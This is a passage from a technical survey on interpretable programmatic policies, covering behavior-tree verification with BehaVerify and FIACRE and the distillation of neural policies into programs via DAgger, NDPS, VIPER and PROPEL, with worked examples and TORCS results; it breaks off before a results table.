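The method solved all its test problems with at most four modes. Inala and colleagues do not recommend it for machines that need many more, because the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) similarly criticizes state machines because their complexity can grow with the square of the number of modes. Four modes have 12 possible transitions between them, and 20 modes have 380. One response is to let each mode do more, as in *Program Machine Policy* (2023), where every mode is a readable program.

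### Assembling and evolving controllers from ready-made parts

AutoMoDe, which Gianpiero Francesca and colleagues introduced in 2014, builds state machines for robot swarms from modules people wrote in advance. Its first version, for a small wheeled robot called the e-puck, had six behaviors, such as moving toward light, and six conditions, such as a black floor. An optimizer chose the modules, connected up to four behaviors as modes and tuned the modules' parameters in simulation. Many transitions are probabilistic, so identical robots in the same situation may act differently.

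The researchers tested the state machines on real robots in two tasks, gathering in one place and foraging. The state machines kept more of their simulated performance than neural networks evolved for the same tasks did, probably because a search restricted to ready-made modules has less room to exploit errors in the simulator. Antoine Ligot and colleagues (2020) later assembled behavior trees from the same modules and concluded that in many settings the trees were no better than state machines.

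Several methods generate behavior trees automatically. The fetch tree came from a planner that works backward from the goal, much as Nilsson advised programmers to do.

Genetic programming can also produce behavior trees. Iovino and colleagues show the kind of tree that an existing method of this type would find for the fetch task, with 9 nodes instead of 14. A condition lets the robot drive to the cube only if the cube is not already in hand, which prevents the chattering described above. Language models write behavior trees too. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), lists such trees among the forms of code that models generate to act.

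### Checking a tree with BehaVerify

BehaVerify is a free tool from Vanderbilt University that checks behavior trees by model checking. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, explain it with a drone that wanders over a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Its tree is short:

```
fallback
    sequence
        drone at goal?
        ask for a new goal
    choose north, south, east or west
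```

The user describes the tree, its surroundings and the specifications in a single file, using a domain-specific language. Variables are either on the blackboard, where nodes can change them during a tick, or in the environment, where they change only between ticks. The drone's chosen direction is on the blackboard, and its position is in the environment. For each action, the user specifies which variables it changes and which results it returns. When several values are possible, as with the direction, the checker examines all of them.

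Specifications can use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what happens along a single run, or computation tree logic (CTL), which can also express that something is possible. For example, the LTL specification "the drone always eventually reaches the goal" is false because the drone might go back and forth between two squares forever, but the CTL specification "from every state, the drone can still reach the goal" is true.

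BehaVerify translates the file into a model for nuXmv, an existing model checker, which either confirms that the model meets a specification or returns a run that violates it. The obvious translation treats every visit to a node as a separate step. Two ticks of the drone's tree then take 15 steps, and the checker has to track which node is active and what each leaf has returned.

The tool avoids this with an encoding called fastforwarding, which turns each tick into one step. This is possible because each node runs at most once per tick, in an order that the tree fixes. If one node adds 1 to x and a later node uses the result, the encoding replaces x with "x + 1" in the later node and needs no intermediate state. A state consists only of the variables at the start of the tick and the choices made during it. Specifications can still refer to values from the middle of a tick.

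Serbinowska and colleagues timed both encodings on trees of increasing size, with a limit of five minutes per run. Times are in seconds:

| Nodes | CTL, fastforwarding | CTL, node by node | LTL, fastforwarding | LTL, node by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | over 300 |
| 519 | 0.24 | over 300 | 13.62 | over 300 |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | over 300 | 153.65 | over 300 |

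These trees are large but have only two blackboard variables, a counter and a true-or-false value. With fastforwarding, the difficulty of checking a tree depends mainly on its variables, so a much smaller tree with more variables can take longer. BehaVerify's standard mode requires every variable to have a limited set of values, so positions have to be grid squares or whole numbers. BehaVerify can also check trees with neural networks in some leaves.

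### Running the model that was checked

Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, translates trees into FIACRE, a formal language for concurrent processes. Each node becomes a process. A parent ticks a child by writing its own name into the child's "caller" field. The child runs, records its result and clears the field, which returns control to the parent. The TINA toolset then computes every state the processes can reach and checks LTL properties against them.

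A second tool, HIPPO, runs the same model on the robot, where the action nodes call the robot's real functions. There is no separate program that might differ from the model, which removes one source of error. Engineers can also add monitors that check for problems during a run. BehaVerify instead generates separate Python or Haskell code from its input file, and can also generate monitors.

Ingrand's main example is a 38-node tree for a drone that surveys an area. It took TINA an hour and 16 minutes to compute the tree's 49 million states. Checking most of the properties then took from under a second to five minutes each. Ingrand proved, among other things, that the drone attempts to land if the battery is critical. A tree from Nav2, a popular navigation system for robots, had 172 million states, which took more than an hour and a half to compute.

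Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the drone's tree in BehaVerify as closely as they could, and found a run in which the battery is critical and the drone does not land. The fault is in a sequence with memory, which first measures the battery and lands the drone if the charge is critical. If the charge is merely low, the sequence sends the drone to a charging station. During that flight, each tick resumes at the flight and skips the measurement, so the drone keeps flying even if the charge becomes critical. The FIACRE code that Ingrand gives for this sequence resumes in the same way.

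Both results are correct because they concern different properties. Ingrand's property applies only when the tree has just measured the battery, and the tree takes no measurements during the flight. The property that failed in BehaVerify requires the drone to be landing whenever the battery is critical and the main part of the tree is active.

BehaVerify took 87 seconds to prove that the drone stays within its height limit, while the FIACRE tools ran out of time after five minutes on the same computer. When Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the tree to use the blackboard instead of memory nodes, the time fell to half a second. The two tools' times are only roughly comparable because they do not model the drone in exactly the same way.

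Nodes with the same name can have memory in one library but not in another. An ordinary sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used library, resumes at the child that was running, while one in PyTrees starts again from its first child. BehaVerify uses the PyTrees behavior. The same tree diagram can therefore be safe in one library and faulty in another.

### What the model must assume about each action

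A model checker works only from the model, so the model must specify what each action can do in the world. By default, Ingrand assumes almost nothing about these effects. At any tick, an action may return success, failure or running, and a condition may return success or failure, regardless of what happened earlier.

This is a cautious choice for safety properties, because the checker covers every result the real nodes can return. It is much too cautious for progress properties. In the fetch tree, for example, "the cube eventually reaches the station" would be false, because "drive to cube" might return running forever. The checker would also examine runs that cannot happen, such as one in which the robot holds the cube before picking anything up.

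In BehaVerify, the user can rule out such runs by stating what each action does. If the user states that every drive ends within ten ticks and every grasp succeeds, the checker can prove that the cube arrives. The proof applies only to robots whose drives and grasps meet those conditions.

Verification also requires assumptions about timing. BehaVerify models every node as returning its result instantly and the world as unchanging during a tick, so an action that takes time must immediately return "running" and continue in the background. Ingrand can instead count each visit to a node as one unit of time, and he used this setting to prove that the drone starts to land within two units of a critical battery measurement.

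Some proofs also establish less than they seem to. Ingrand proved that the drone never flies higher than 6 meters, but the checker examined the flight level, a number in the tree that never exceeds 3. During the survey, the tree commands a height in meters of twice that level. The proof does not cover a gust of wind that lifts the drone higher, or an altimeter that reads too low.

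## Copying a trained neural network into a program

Because a search over program structures cannot follow a gradient, as neural network training can, one approach is to train a network first and then search for a program that copies it. The network is called the oracle, and the copying is called distillation. Copying gives the search more feedback than judging programs by their return, which provides only one number for a whole run. The search can compare the program's action with the oracle's at every recorded step, without a new run.

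Verma and colleagues used this approach in 2018 in a framework called programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning. A problem in the framework consists of an environment, a reward and a sketch. Their search algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), builds on an older imitation learning method called DAgger.

### DAgger: labeling the learner's own mistakes

A policy fitted to recordings of an expert often fails because its mistakes compound, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings have no examples of how to get back from the edge. Once the fitted policy drifts to the edge, it is likely to make further mistakes. If it errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes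 in a run of T steps. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, that is up to 10 mistakes per run, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) starts with the same recording and first copy. It then runs the copy, records every state the copy reaches, and labels each one with the action the expert would take there. It adds these labeled states to the data, fits a new copy to all of the data, and repeats. Finally, it returns the copy that did best in validation.

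Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A human player supplied the correct steering. When the learner trained only on the human's laps, more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were very similar. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

Under certain conditions, DAgger guarantees that the copy's extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the data from all rounds, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. u is small if the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, but it can be as large as T if one mistake can ruin the whole run, in which case the guarantee is no better than before.

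### How the program search works

NDPS applies the same idea to programs:

1. Train the oracle by reinforcement learning, let it drive a lap, and record its observations and actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that the sketch allows, fit their constants to the recorded actions, and run the closest imitators. Start from the one with the highest return.
3. Drive a lap with the current program and add the situations it reaches to the data, each with the action the oracle would have taken.
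4. Generate programs similar to the current one, fit their constants, and pick the one closest to the oracle on all the data.
5. Run the new program. If it earns more than the last one, go back to step 3. Otherwise, stop and return the last one.

The distance between a program e and the oracle e_N is

d(e_N, e) = Σ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖

The sum runs over the recorded histories h, and each term is the gap between the oracle's action and the program's. If the oracle outputs steering values of 0.3 and −0.1 for two histories and the program outputs 0.2 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

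In step 4, the search generates similar programs by replacing the current program's constants with blanks, deleting some of its parts and generating replacements by the rules of the sketch, trying shorter versions first. Bayesian optimization then fills in the blanks in the resulting templates. It estimates statistically how the distance depends on the constants and uses that estimate to choose which values to try next.

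For simple games with two or three possible actions, an SMT solver found better constants than Bayesian optimization did. On CartPole, programs with the solver's constants averaged 183 points out of 200, against 143 with Bayesian optimization. The neural oracle exceeded the score of 195 that counts as solving the task, but neither set of programs reached it.

### Reading the racing program

The main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering. The sketch allows any number of PID controllers, with conditions that choose between them. After training on a track called Aalborg, NDPS returned this program for acceleration, given here in plainer notation:

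```
if −0.001 < position < 0.001 then
      3.97 × (0.44 − rpm)
    + 0.01 × (sum of 0.44 − rpm over the last 5 readings)
    + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
else
      3.97 × (0.40 − rpm)
    + 0.01 × (sum of 0.40 − rpm over the last 5 readings)
    + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

The program uses only two of the 29 sensors. "Position" is the car's distance from the center line, on a scale where the track's edges are at −1 and 1. "Rpm" is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1.

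The first line checks whether the car is almost exactly on the center line. If it is, the next three lines form a PID controller with a target engine speed of 0.44. If not, the last three lines use the same three constants with a target of 0.40. Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.42. On the center line, the first term is 3.97 × 0.02, or about 0.079, the second adds 0.001, and the third is zero, so the car accelerates gently. Away from the center line, the same calculation gives about −0.080, so the car slows down. Verma's thesis describes a similar program as accelerating if the car is aligned with the track's axis and otherwise slowing down.

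At a steady engine speed, the second term is only about 1% of the first. The third term strongly damps sudden changes. If the engine speed rises from 0.41 to 0.42 in one step, that term is −0.49, six times the size of the first. On a track 10 meters wide, the condition holds only within 5 millimeters of the center line. The steering program is a single PID controller that aims for the center line, so the car probably settles that close to it only on straight stretches. If so, the condition works as a test for whether the road is straight.

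### Lap times and robustness

The programs were slower than the neural oracle on both training tracks. CG-Speedway-1 is the easier of the two:

| Policy | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural oracle | 54.27 s | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS, no conditions allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without an oracle | 2:07.09 | none |
| NDPS without the program's own laps (step 3) | none | none |
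| Search without a sketch | none | none |

"None" means that twelve hours of search found no program that could finish the race. The NDPS program took 13% longer per lap than the oracle on CG-Speedway-1, the easier track, and 45% longer on Aalborg. The failure without step 3 fits the argument for DAgger, since that version got no guidance once the program strayed from the oracle's path. A program without conditions, which used one PID controller for acceleration and one for steering, did nearly as well on CG-Speedway-1 and was about six seconds a lap slower on Aalborg.

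The programs drove more smoothly than the oracle. On Aalborg, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.25 for the program and 0.90 for the oracle. The programs also coped better with faulty sensors. Verma and colleagues randomly blocked the engine-speed and position sensors, which they chose because the programs depend on them. With a 50% chance of blocking, the program drove 1,477 meters on Aalborg before it crashed, and the oracle drove 71 meters. At 90%, the distances were 287 and 20 meters.

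The researchers then ran each policy on two tracks it had not trained on. The programs finished all four races, and the oracles crashed in all four. Rajabpour and colleagues later found, however, that neural policies often finish these tracks too if their training reward puts less weight on speed.

### What Verma and colleagues proved

The first property, smoothness, is that the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if the changes between recent engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006. Verma and colleagues proved this automatically, but the program is short enough to check by hand. The third term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.293, and the first by 3.97 × 0.006, or 0.024. If the car also crosses the 0.001 line, the target jumps by 0.04, which adds 3.97 × 0.04, or 0.159, plus 0.002 from the second term, for a total of about 0.478.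 Verma and colleagues also proved a similar property for a steering program, with a limit of 0.11.

The second property is that, for any engine speed from 0 to 1 and any position from −1 to 1, the acceleration command lies between −54.53 and 53.03 and the steering command between −101.08 and 101.08. Verma and colleagues say these bounds are not very useful in TORCS, because the simulator clips commands to a much smaller range. They see the result as a demonstration for systems without such clipping.

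Both properties concern only the commands sent to the car, so neither shows that the car stays on the track. The researchers could not prove even these properties for the oracle, which had three layers of 600 nodes each. A leading verification tool of the time had been tried only on networks up to 300 nodes wide.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

The distance measure in NDPS gives errors of the same size equal weight everywhere, although a small steering error that is harmless on an empty straight may end the race beside a wall. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this for decision trees with an algorithm called VIPER. They chose trees because a large enough tree can represent a complex policy, and its simple structure makes it easy to verify.

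VIPER uses the oracle's Q-function, which many reinforcement learning methods learn, as well as its choice of action. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the policy takes action a in state s and the oracle takes over from the next step. V(s) is the expected return if the oracle is in control from state s onward. Taking action a in state s therefore lowers the expected return by V(s) − Q(s, a), which is zero for the oracle's own choice.

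These losses add up exactly to the difference in expected return between the oracle and the tree. If the tree controls the first t steps of a run and the oracle controls the rest, giving the tree one more step lowers the expected return by the loss for the tree's action in the state it has reached. Extending the tree's control one step at a time, from no steps to the whole run, takes the expected return from the oracle's to the tree's.

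Standard tree-learning software, however, mainly counts right and wrong answers. VIPER therefore gives each state a single weight, the cost of the worst possible action there:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

The cost is zero if the tree agrees with the oracle and at most w(s) if it disagrees. The total weight of the states where they disagree is therefore an upper limit on the total cost. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree, it draws a new training set from the collected states, with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the oracle has no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of the oracle's probability for each action instead.

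The weights matter most when the tree has to be small. Suppose an oracle drives the wall-following robot and produces 100 recorded states, with these made-up values:

| Situation | States | Oracle's action | V | Q of worst action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall ahead (front ≤ 30, right ≤ 20) | 10 | spin-left | 8 | −10 | 18 |
| Clear ahead, side wall far (front > 30, right > 20) | 40 | curve-right | 8 | 7 | 1 |
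| Clear ahead, side wall near (front > 30, right ≤ 20) | 50 | straight | 8 | 7 | 1 |

If the tree can have only one condition, there are two main candidates:

- **"If right > 20 then curve-right else straight"** agrees with the oracle in 90 states. Its 10 mistakes have a total weight of 180.
- **"If front > 30 then straight else spin-left"** agrees in only 60 states. Its 40 mistakes have a total weight of 40.

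Plain imitation picks the first tree, which drives the robot into every wall it meets. The tree's only condition tests a distinction that is common but hardly matters. VIPER picks the second tree, which follows walls poorly but avoids collisions. Plain imitation can also find a good policy here if the tree is allowed two conditions. Such a tree could agree with the oracle in all 100 states, and would be the wall follower from the first section.

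Bastani and colleagues constructed a more extreme case in which the only two policies available are "always go left" and "always go right". The "always go left" policy takes the same action as the oracle in all but one of the states it visits, yet it earns no reward. Always going right earns nearly as much reward as the oracle, even though the two policies choose different actions almost everywhere.

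They also measured the effect on the Atari game Pong, giving the tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. Scores run from −21 to 21. These are the smallest trees that reached a given score:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

For a version of CartPole where the cart must also move right, a tree with a single condition achieved the maximum score. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189. A tree of that size is too large to read, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees they could verify, not necessarily read. For example, after correcting one fault, they proved that a tree for a simplified Pong never loses.

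Their theoretical guarantee does not cover the trees, because it requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function that tree learning lacks. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

### An oracle trained without the program in mind

NDPS and VIPER both train the oracle first and then leave it fixed, so a bad oracle leads to a bad program. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) trained 25 oracles on each of five TORCS tracks and applied both methods to them. Between 24% of the oracles (on the easiest track) and 92% (on the hardest) crashed. On each track, the NDPS programs and VIPER trees crashed at exactly the same rate as the oracles.

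Even a good oracle can give poor guidance, because DAgger queries it in states that the copy reaches by mistake, where the oracle may have had little training. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) raises this problem and also shows that an oracle's behavior can contain detail not worth copying. In a task where the policy swings up a pendulum and balances it, the search had found a short, working program after four rounds. By round 56 the program resembled the network more closely but had grown to 121 symbols, for only a minor gain.

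A more basic problem is that the program may be unable to express the oracle's behavior, which is why Inala and colleagues had their teacher revise its plans to suit the student. Suppose an oracle avoids an obstacle by steering fully left (−1) in half of the recorded states and fully right (+1) in the other half, depending on a sensor that the sketch leaves out. The program then has to give the same command c in all of them. For each pair of one left and one right state, the total distance is |c − 1| + |c + 1|, which equals 2 for every c between −1 and 1. Driving straight into the obstacle therefore scores as well as always passing it on the left. NDPS might still reject the bad program because running it gives a low return. VIPER's weights would not help much, because they count a harmless switch from left to right as heavily as a crash. An oracle that always passed on the left could get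 the same return, and the program could copy it exactly, but the oracle's training does not favor that choice.

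## Alternating between a neural network and a program

In 2019, Verma and colleagues addressed this mismatch between oracle and program with PROPEL (imitation-projected programmatic reinforcement learning). It trains a network as a correction to the current program, fits a new program to the corrected behavior, and repeats. In the obstacle example from the previous section, if the current program already steers slightly right, steering further right helps in every state, whatever the missing sensor reads. The program can therefore copy the correction.

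### Optimization with a constraint

PROPEL's goal is to minimize J(π), the expected discounted cost of a run, over all policies π that are programs in the chosen language. A standard method for such constrained problems is projected gradient descent. It takes a step in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, ignoring the constraint, and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. Programs have no usable gradient, so PROPEL takes the step in a larger space of mixed policies:

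h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

Here π(s) is the program's action in state s, f(s) is a correction from a neural network, and λ is a constant that sets the weight of the correction. Each round has three steps:

1. Give the network f random weights.
2. Hold the program fixed and improve f by policy gradient: f ← f − ηλ∇J(π + λf). The learning rate η sets the size of each change.
3. Project the mixture back to a program. This is a DAgger loop with h as the oracle, and its result is the starting program for the next round.

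Verma and colleagues did the projection with either NDPS's program search or a standard algorithm for regression trees, which are decision trees with numbers at their leaves. States from earlier rounds remain useful because the new mixture can label them without driving the car again. NDPS and VIPER amount to a PROPEL run that stops after its first projection.

### One round by hand

Suppose a robot should drive along a line parallel to a wall, and the only programs the language allows are those that steer k degrees back toward the line for every 10 cm of error. The robot is 10 cm too close to the wall as often as it is 10 cm too far from it. The best steering angle is 3 degrees when it is too close and 1 degree when it is too far, so no single k suits both.

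Mistakes near the wall are more dangerous, so the cost is 3 × (angle − 3)² when the robot is too close and (angle − 1)² when it is too far. J is the sum of the two. The current program has k = 1, which gives J = 12. Two corrections, one for each situation, stand in for the network, and both start at 0. λ is 0.5 and η is 0.4.

- **Update:** When the robot is too close, the slope of the cost is 6 × (1 − 3) = −12, so the correction becomes 0.4 × 0.5 × 12 = 2.4. When it is too far, the slope is zero and the correction stays at 0.
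- **Mixture:** The angles are now 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.2 and 1. The cost falls to 1.92.
- **Projection:** The k with the smallest squared distance from 2.2 and 1 is their average, 1.6. The cost rises to 6.24, which is still about half of what it was at the start.

The second round gives k = 1.96 and a cost of 4.17. Further rounds approach k = 2.5 and a cost of 3, the lowest any program in this language can reach.

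Copying a perfect oracle would give a worse result than PROPEL. The oracle steers 3 degrees in one situation and 1 degree in the other, so the closest program has k = 2 and a cost of 4. PROPEL does better because the slope is steeper where mistakes add more to the cost, so the dangerous situation has more influence on the program.

This advantage depends on small steps. If each round trained the correction until it stopped improving, the mixture would always steer 3 degrees and 1 degree, and every projection would return k = 2. In practice, Verma and colleagues often take many gradient steps before each projection, because a single step changes little.

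### The regret bound and its assumptions

Regret is the extra cost of the programs found compared with the best program in the language. Verma and colleagues proved that, with a suitable learning rate, the expected regret, averaged over all rounds, is

O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

The O means "at most a constant times". The symbols are:

- **T:** the number of rounds.
- **σ:** the noise in the gradient estimates, which come from a limited number of runs.
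- **ε:** the projection error, or how far the program found may be from the program closest to the mixture.
- **β:** the bias, or how far the gradient estimates are off on average.

If σ and the constant are both 1, ε is 0.01 and there is no bias, the bound is 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.1. Projection errors do not build up from round to round, but they limit how good the result can get. The bound does not cover the gap between the best program and a neural policy. It also applies to the average over all rounds, while PROPEL returns the last program.

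The proof needs J to be convex, which means that the J of a blend of two policies is never higher than the same blend of their J values. The obstacle example violates this because passing on the left and passing on the right both have a low J, but their average drives straight into the obstacle. Verma acknowledges in the thesis that it may be impossible to check convexity for a given task, and that the guarantees can fail without it, but expects it to hold in most cases.

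The set of programs must also be convex, meaning that a blend of two programs is itself a program in the set. Policies that choose at random among several programs would meet this condition, but PROPEL returns a single program. The projection error must stay below ε in every round. DAgger can ensure this when the imitation loss is convex, but NDPS's search over program structures is a heuristic without such a guarantee.

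A second version of the bound, O(λσ√(1/T + ε) + λ²L²), describes the effect of λ, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. This bound cannot hold for arbitrarily small λ with the same hidden constant, because it goes to zero as λ does, but the program would never change if λ were zero.

### Results on five tracks

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on the same five TORCS tracks as NDPS and VIPER, again with 25 random seeds. They trained the neural policy with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients), a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, and PROPEL also used DDPG for its updates. Each policy drove a three-lap race, and its best lap counted. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of seeds that crashed. A dash means more than half crashed.

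| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.92 (0%) | 322.59 (0%) | 244.19 (0%) | 340.29 (0%) | 402.89 (0%) |
| Neural policy | 78.82 (24%) | 89.71 (28%) | 101.06 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| NDPS | 108.25 (24%) | 126.80 (28%) | 163.25 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| VIPER | 83.60 (24%) | 87.53 (28%) | 110.57 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
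| PROPEL, programs | 93.67 (4%) | 119.17 (4%) | 147.28 (12%) | 124.58 (16%) | 256.59 (16%) |
| PROPEL, trees | 78.33 (4%) | 79.39 (4%) | 109.83 (16%) | 118.80 (24%) | 236.01 (36%) |

PROPEL's policies crashed less often than the other learned policies on every track. On the three tracks where most neural policies finished, its programs were 6% to 13% faster than those from NDPS, but 19% to 46% slower than the neural policies. Its trees matched the neural policy's speed on G-Track, and were faster on E-Road and slower on Aalborg.

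The medians partly reflect the crash rates, because a crash counts as an infinite lap time. On G-Track, six of the 25 neural policies crashed, so their median is the 13th fastest of 19 finishers. Only one tree crashed, so the trees' median is the 13th fastest of 24. The trees' half-second lead could therefore come entirely from their lower crash rate.

Verma and colleagues also tested the policies trained on each of the five tracks on the other four, which makes 20 combinations. PROPEL's programs finished the new track with at least half of their seeds in ten combinations, the trees in five and the neural policies in two. But eight of the neural policies' 18 failures involve policies trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, and most of those policies could not finish their own track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that PROPEL's programs would also fail on new tracks if the search found programs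 that were faster on the training track.

PROPEL's advantage over NDPS may not carry over to other tasks. On Pendulum, where scores closer to zero are better, Verma and colleagues report −436 for NDPS, −188 for PROPEL's programs, −139 for its trees and −133 for the neural policy. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, measured −147 for NDPS with a language of conditions and weighted sums. They left PROPEL out of their comparison because Qiu and Zhu had found that NDPS did better on this kind of control task.

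### The role of the hand-written controller

All the PROPEL results in the table come from runs that started with the hand-written controller in the first row, a simple PID controller that is very slow but never crashes. The neural policies, NDPS and VIPER did not have this help. Verma and colleagues also started PROPEL from the neural policies:

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
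|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROPEL, programs | 97.76 (12%) | 108.06 (8%) | 140.48 (48%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| PROPEL, trees | 78.47 (16%) | 85.46 (4%) | – (56%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |

On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, these runs crashed exactly as often as the neural policies they started from. PROPEL's success on the two hardest tracks therefore depended on the hand-written controller. On the other three tracks, the programs from these runs were 10% to 15% faster than those from NDPS, which also started from a neural policy, so the repeated rounds seem to help. On E-Road and Aalborg, they were also faster than the programs that started from the hand-written controller, although on Aalborg they crashed four times as often.

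### A program and a proof

One of PROPEL's acceleration programs has the same structure as the NDPS program in the previous section but different numbers. The condition holds within 0.011 of the center line, the target engine speeds are 0.45 and 0.39, and the controllers' constants are 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39. Z3 took 0.49 seconds to prove a smoothness property: if the changes between recent engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.003, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next.

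The hand calculation used for the NDPS program gives a tighter limit here, about 0.39. Like the NDPS proofs, this calculation covers only the command sent to the car.

### Starting each search from the last program

PROPEL searches over programs in its projection step. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* offers a way to reuse work between rounds by searching only near the previous program. The method tries all replacements up to a certain depth at every location in the program. Replacements must be of the right type, so a number can replace a number but not a condition.

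The search can also reuse the part it replaces as a building block that counts as a single step of depth, so programs can grow well beyond the depth limit over several rounds. For example, the search could start from "if front > 30 then straight else spin-left" and replace "straight" with "if right > 20 then curve-right else straight". The result is the wall follower from the first section.

In a test on 100 randomly generated programs, the search had to reconstruct each program's behavior from ten inputs and outputs. It matched many of them exactly but made no progress on a few. Because the search is deterministic, it stays stuck once no nearby program fits the same data better. Small steps still take much less computation, since one round at depth five examines about as many programs as 20 rounds at depth four.

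The short pendulum program mentioned in the previous section is

torque = sin θ × cos(exp(sign(v − 1 + exp(cos θ)²)))

where θ is the angle from upright and v is the angular velocity. It looks obscure, but the sign function returns only 1 or −1 (or 0 in the borderline case), so the whole cosine is either −0.91 or 0.93. The program is really an if-then-else that chooses between pushing the pendulum one way and pushing it the other.

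The paper also describes a full loop in which reinforcement learning improves the policy between projections, but its experiments kept the oracle fixed, so they test a new projection step but not the alternation.

Some later methods improve programs over several rounds without training a neural correction. *Can You Improve My Code?* (2023) applies program synthesis directly to an existing program to improve its score on an objective. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) converts one run of a computer-operating agent into a program, then alternately tests and repairs it. In *Program Distillation* (2026), a language model with fixed weights guides the revisions. Other methods keep PROPEL's loop and add a safety proof for each new program.

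## Making the search over programs continuous

PROPEL trains its neural correction with gradients, but it still needs a discrete search to find the next program in each round. Other methods use continuous optimization for the search itself. Some blend many programs into one smooth policy, some represent each program as a point in a continuous space, and some train a network to generate formulas.

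### Blending branches and grammar rules

To make "if x > 0 then E1 else E2" smooth, a relaxation runs both branches and mixes their outputs:

σ(βx) × E1 + (1 − σ(βx)) × E2

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. The constant β sets how steep the rise is.

Suppose E1 is the action +1, E2 is −1, and x is 0.5. With a steepness of 1, σ(0.5) is 0.622, so the output is 0.622 − 0.378, or about 0.245. With a steepness of 10, the output is 0.987, and an ordinary if-then-else would give 1. If someone trains the program with a steepness of 1 and then converts it to an ordinary one, the command in this state becomes about four times as strong, although training tuned everything else to the weaker command.

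A steeper blend narrows this gap but weakens the gradient. At x = 0.5, moving the threshold changes the output at a rate of 0.47 with a steepness of 1, 0.13 with a steepness of 10, and almost zero with a steepness of 100. The gap also remains close to the threshold, where the output at x = 0.05 is 0.245 again with a steepness of 10.

The choice between grammar rules can be smooth too. Each rule that could fill a placeholder gets a weight w, and the softmax function divides each eʷ by the sum of all of them to give shares that add up to 1. The policy's output is the average of the candidates' outputs, weighted by these shares. After training, only the rule with the largest share stays, which can also make the final program behave differently from the trained mixture. If the constant −1 has a share of 0.6 and the constant +1 has 0.4, the mixture outputs −0.2, which may be the right command,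 but the final program outputs −1.

### Training all the programs at once

Qiu and Zhu use both relaxations. Their programs are chains of the form "if B then C else E", where each condition B compares a weighted sum of the inputs with zero, C is a controller, and E is either a final controller or another link of the chain. The method builds one large mixture of all programs up to a set depth, usually six, and trains it by reinforcement learning:

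1. Hold the rule weights fixed and improve the parameters, such as the weights inside the conditions.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and improve the rule weights.
3. Repeat until the return stops rising. Then go through the mixture from the top down and keep the strongest rule at each placeholder.
4. Train the remaining program further, starting from the parameters it already has.

Step 4 lets the program adapt to the loss of the other rules. The branches need no such repair because Qiu and Zhu never convert them. The finished program still blends its branches, so its "if" is not an ordinary "if". For mountain car, the task with the weak car in a valley, they print this program:

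```
if 0.88 + 0.1 × position + 128.1 × velocity > 0 then 0.92
else −0.95
```

They explain it as pushing the car in the direction it is already moving. For a car at rest at position −0.5, however, the condition's value is 0.83 and the sigmoid gives 0.70, so the force is 0.35, not the 0.92 that an ordinary if-then-else would give. At a velocity of 0.03, the two forces differ by only about 0.02. Verifying the program as an if-then-else would therefore mean verifying a slightly different policy.

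Qiu and Zhu compared their programs with neural policies, programs that copy those policies in the style of NDPS, and VIPER's trees. These are average returns over three runs on simulated walking and running robots:

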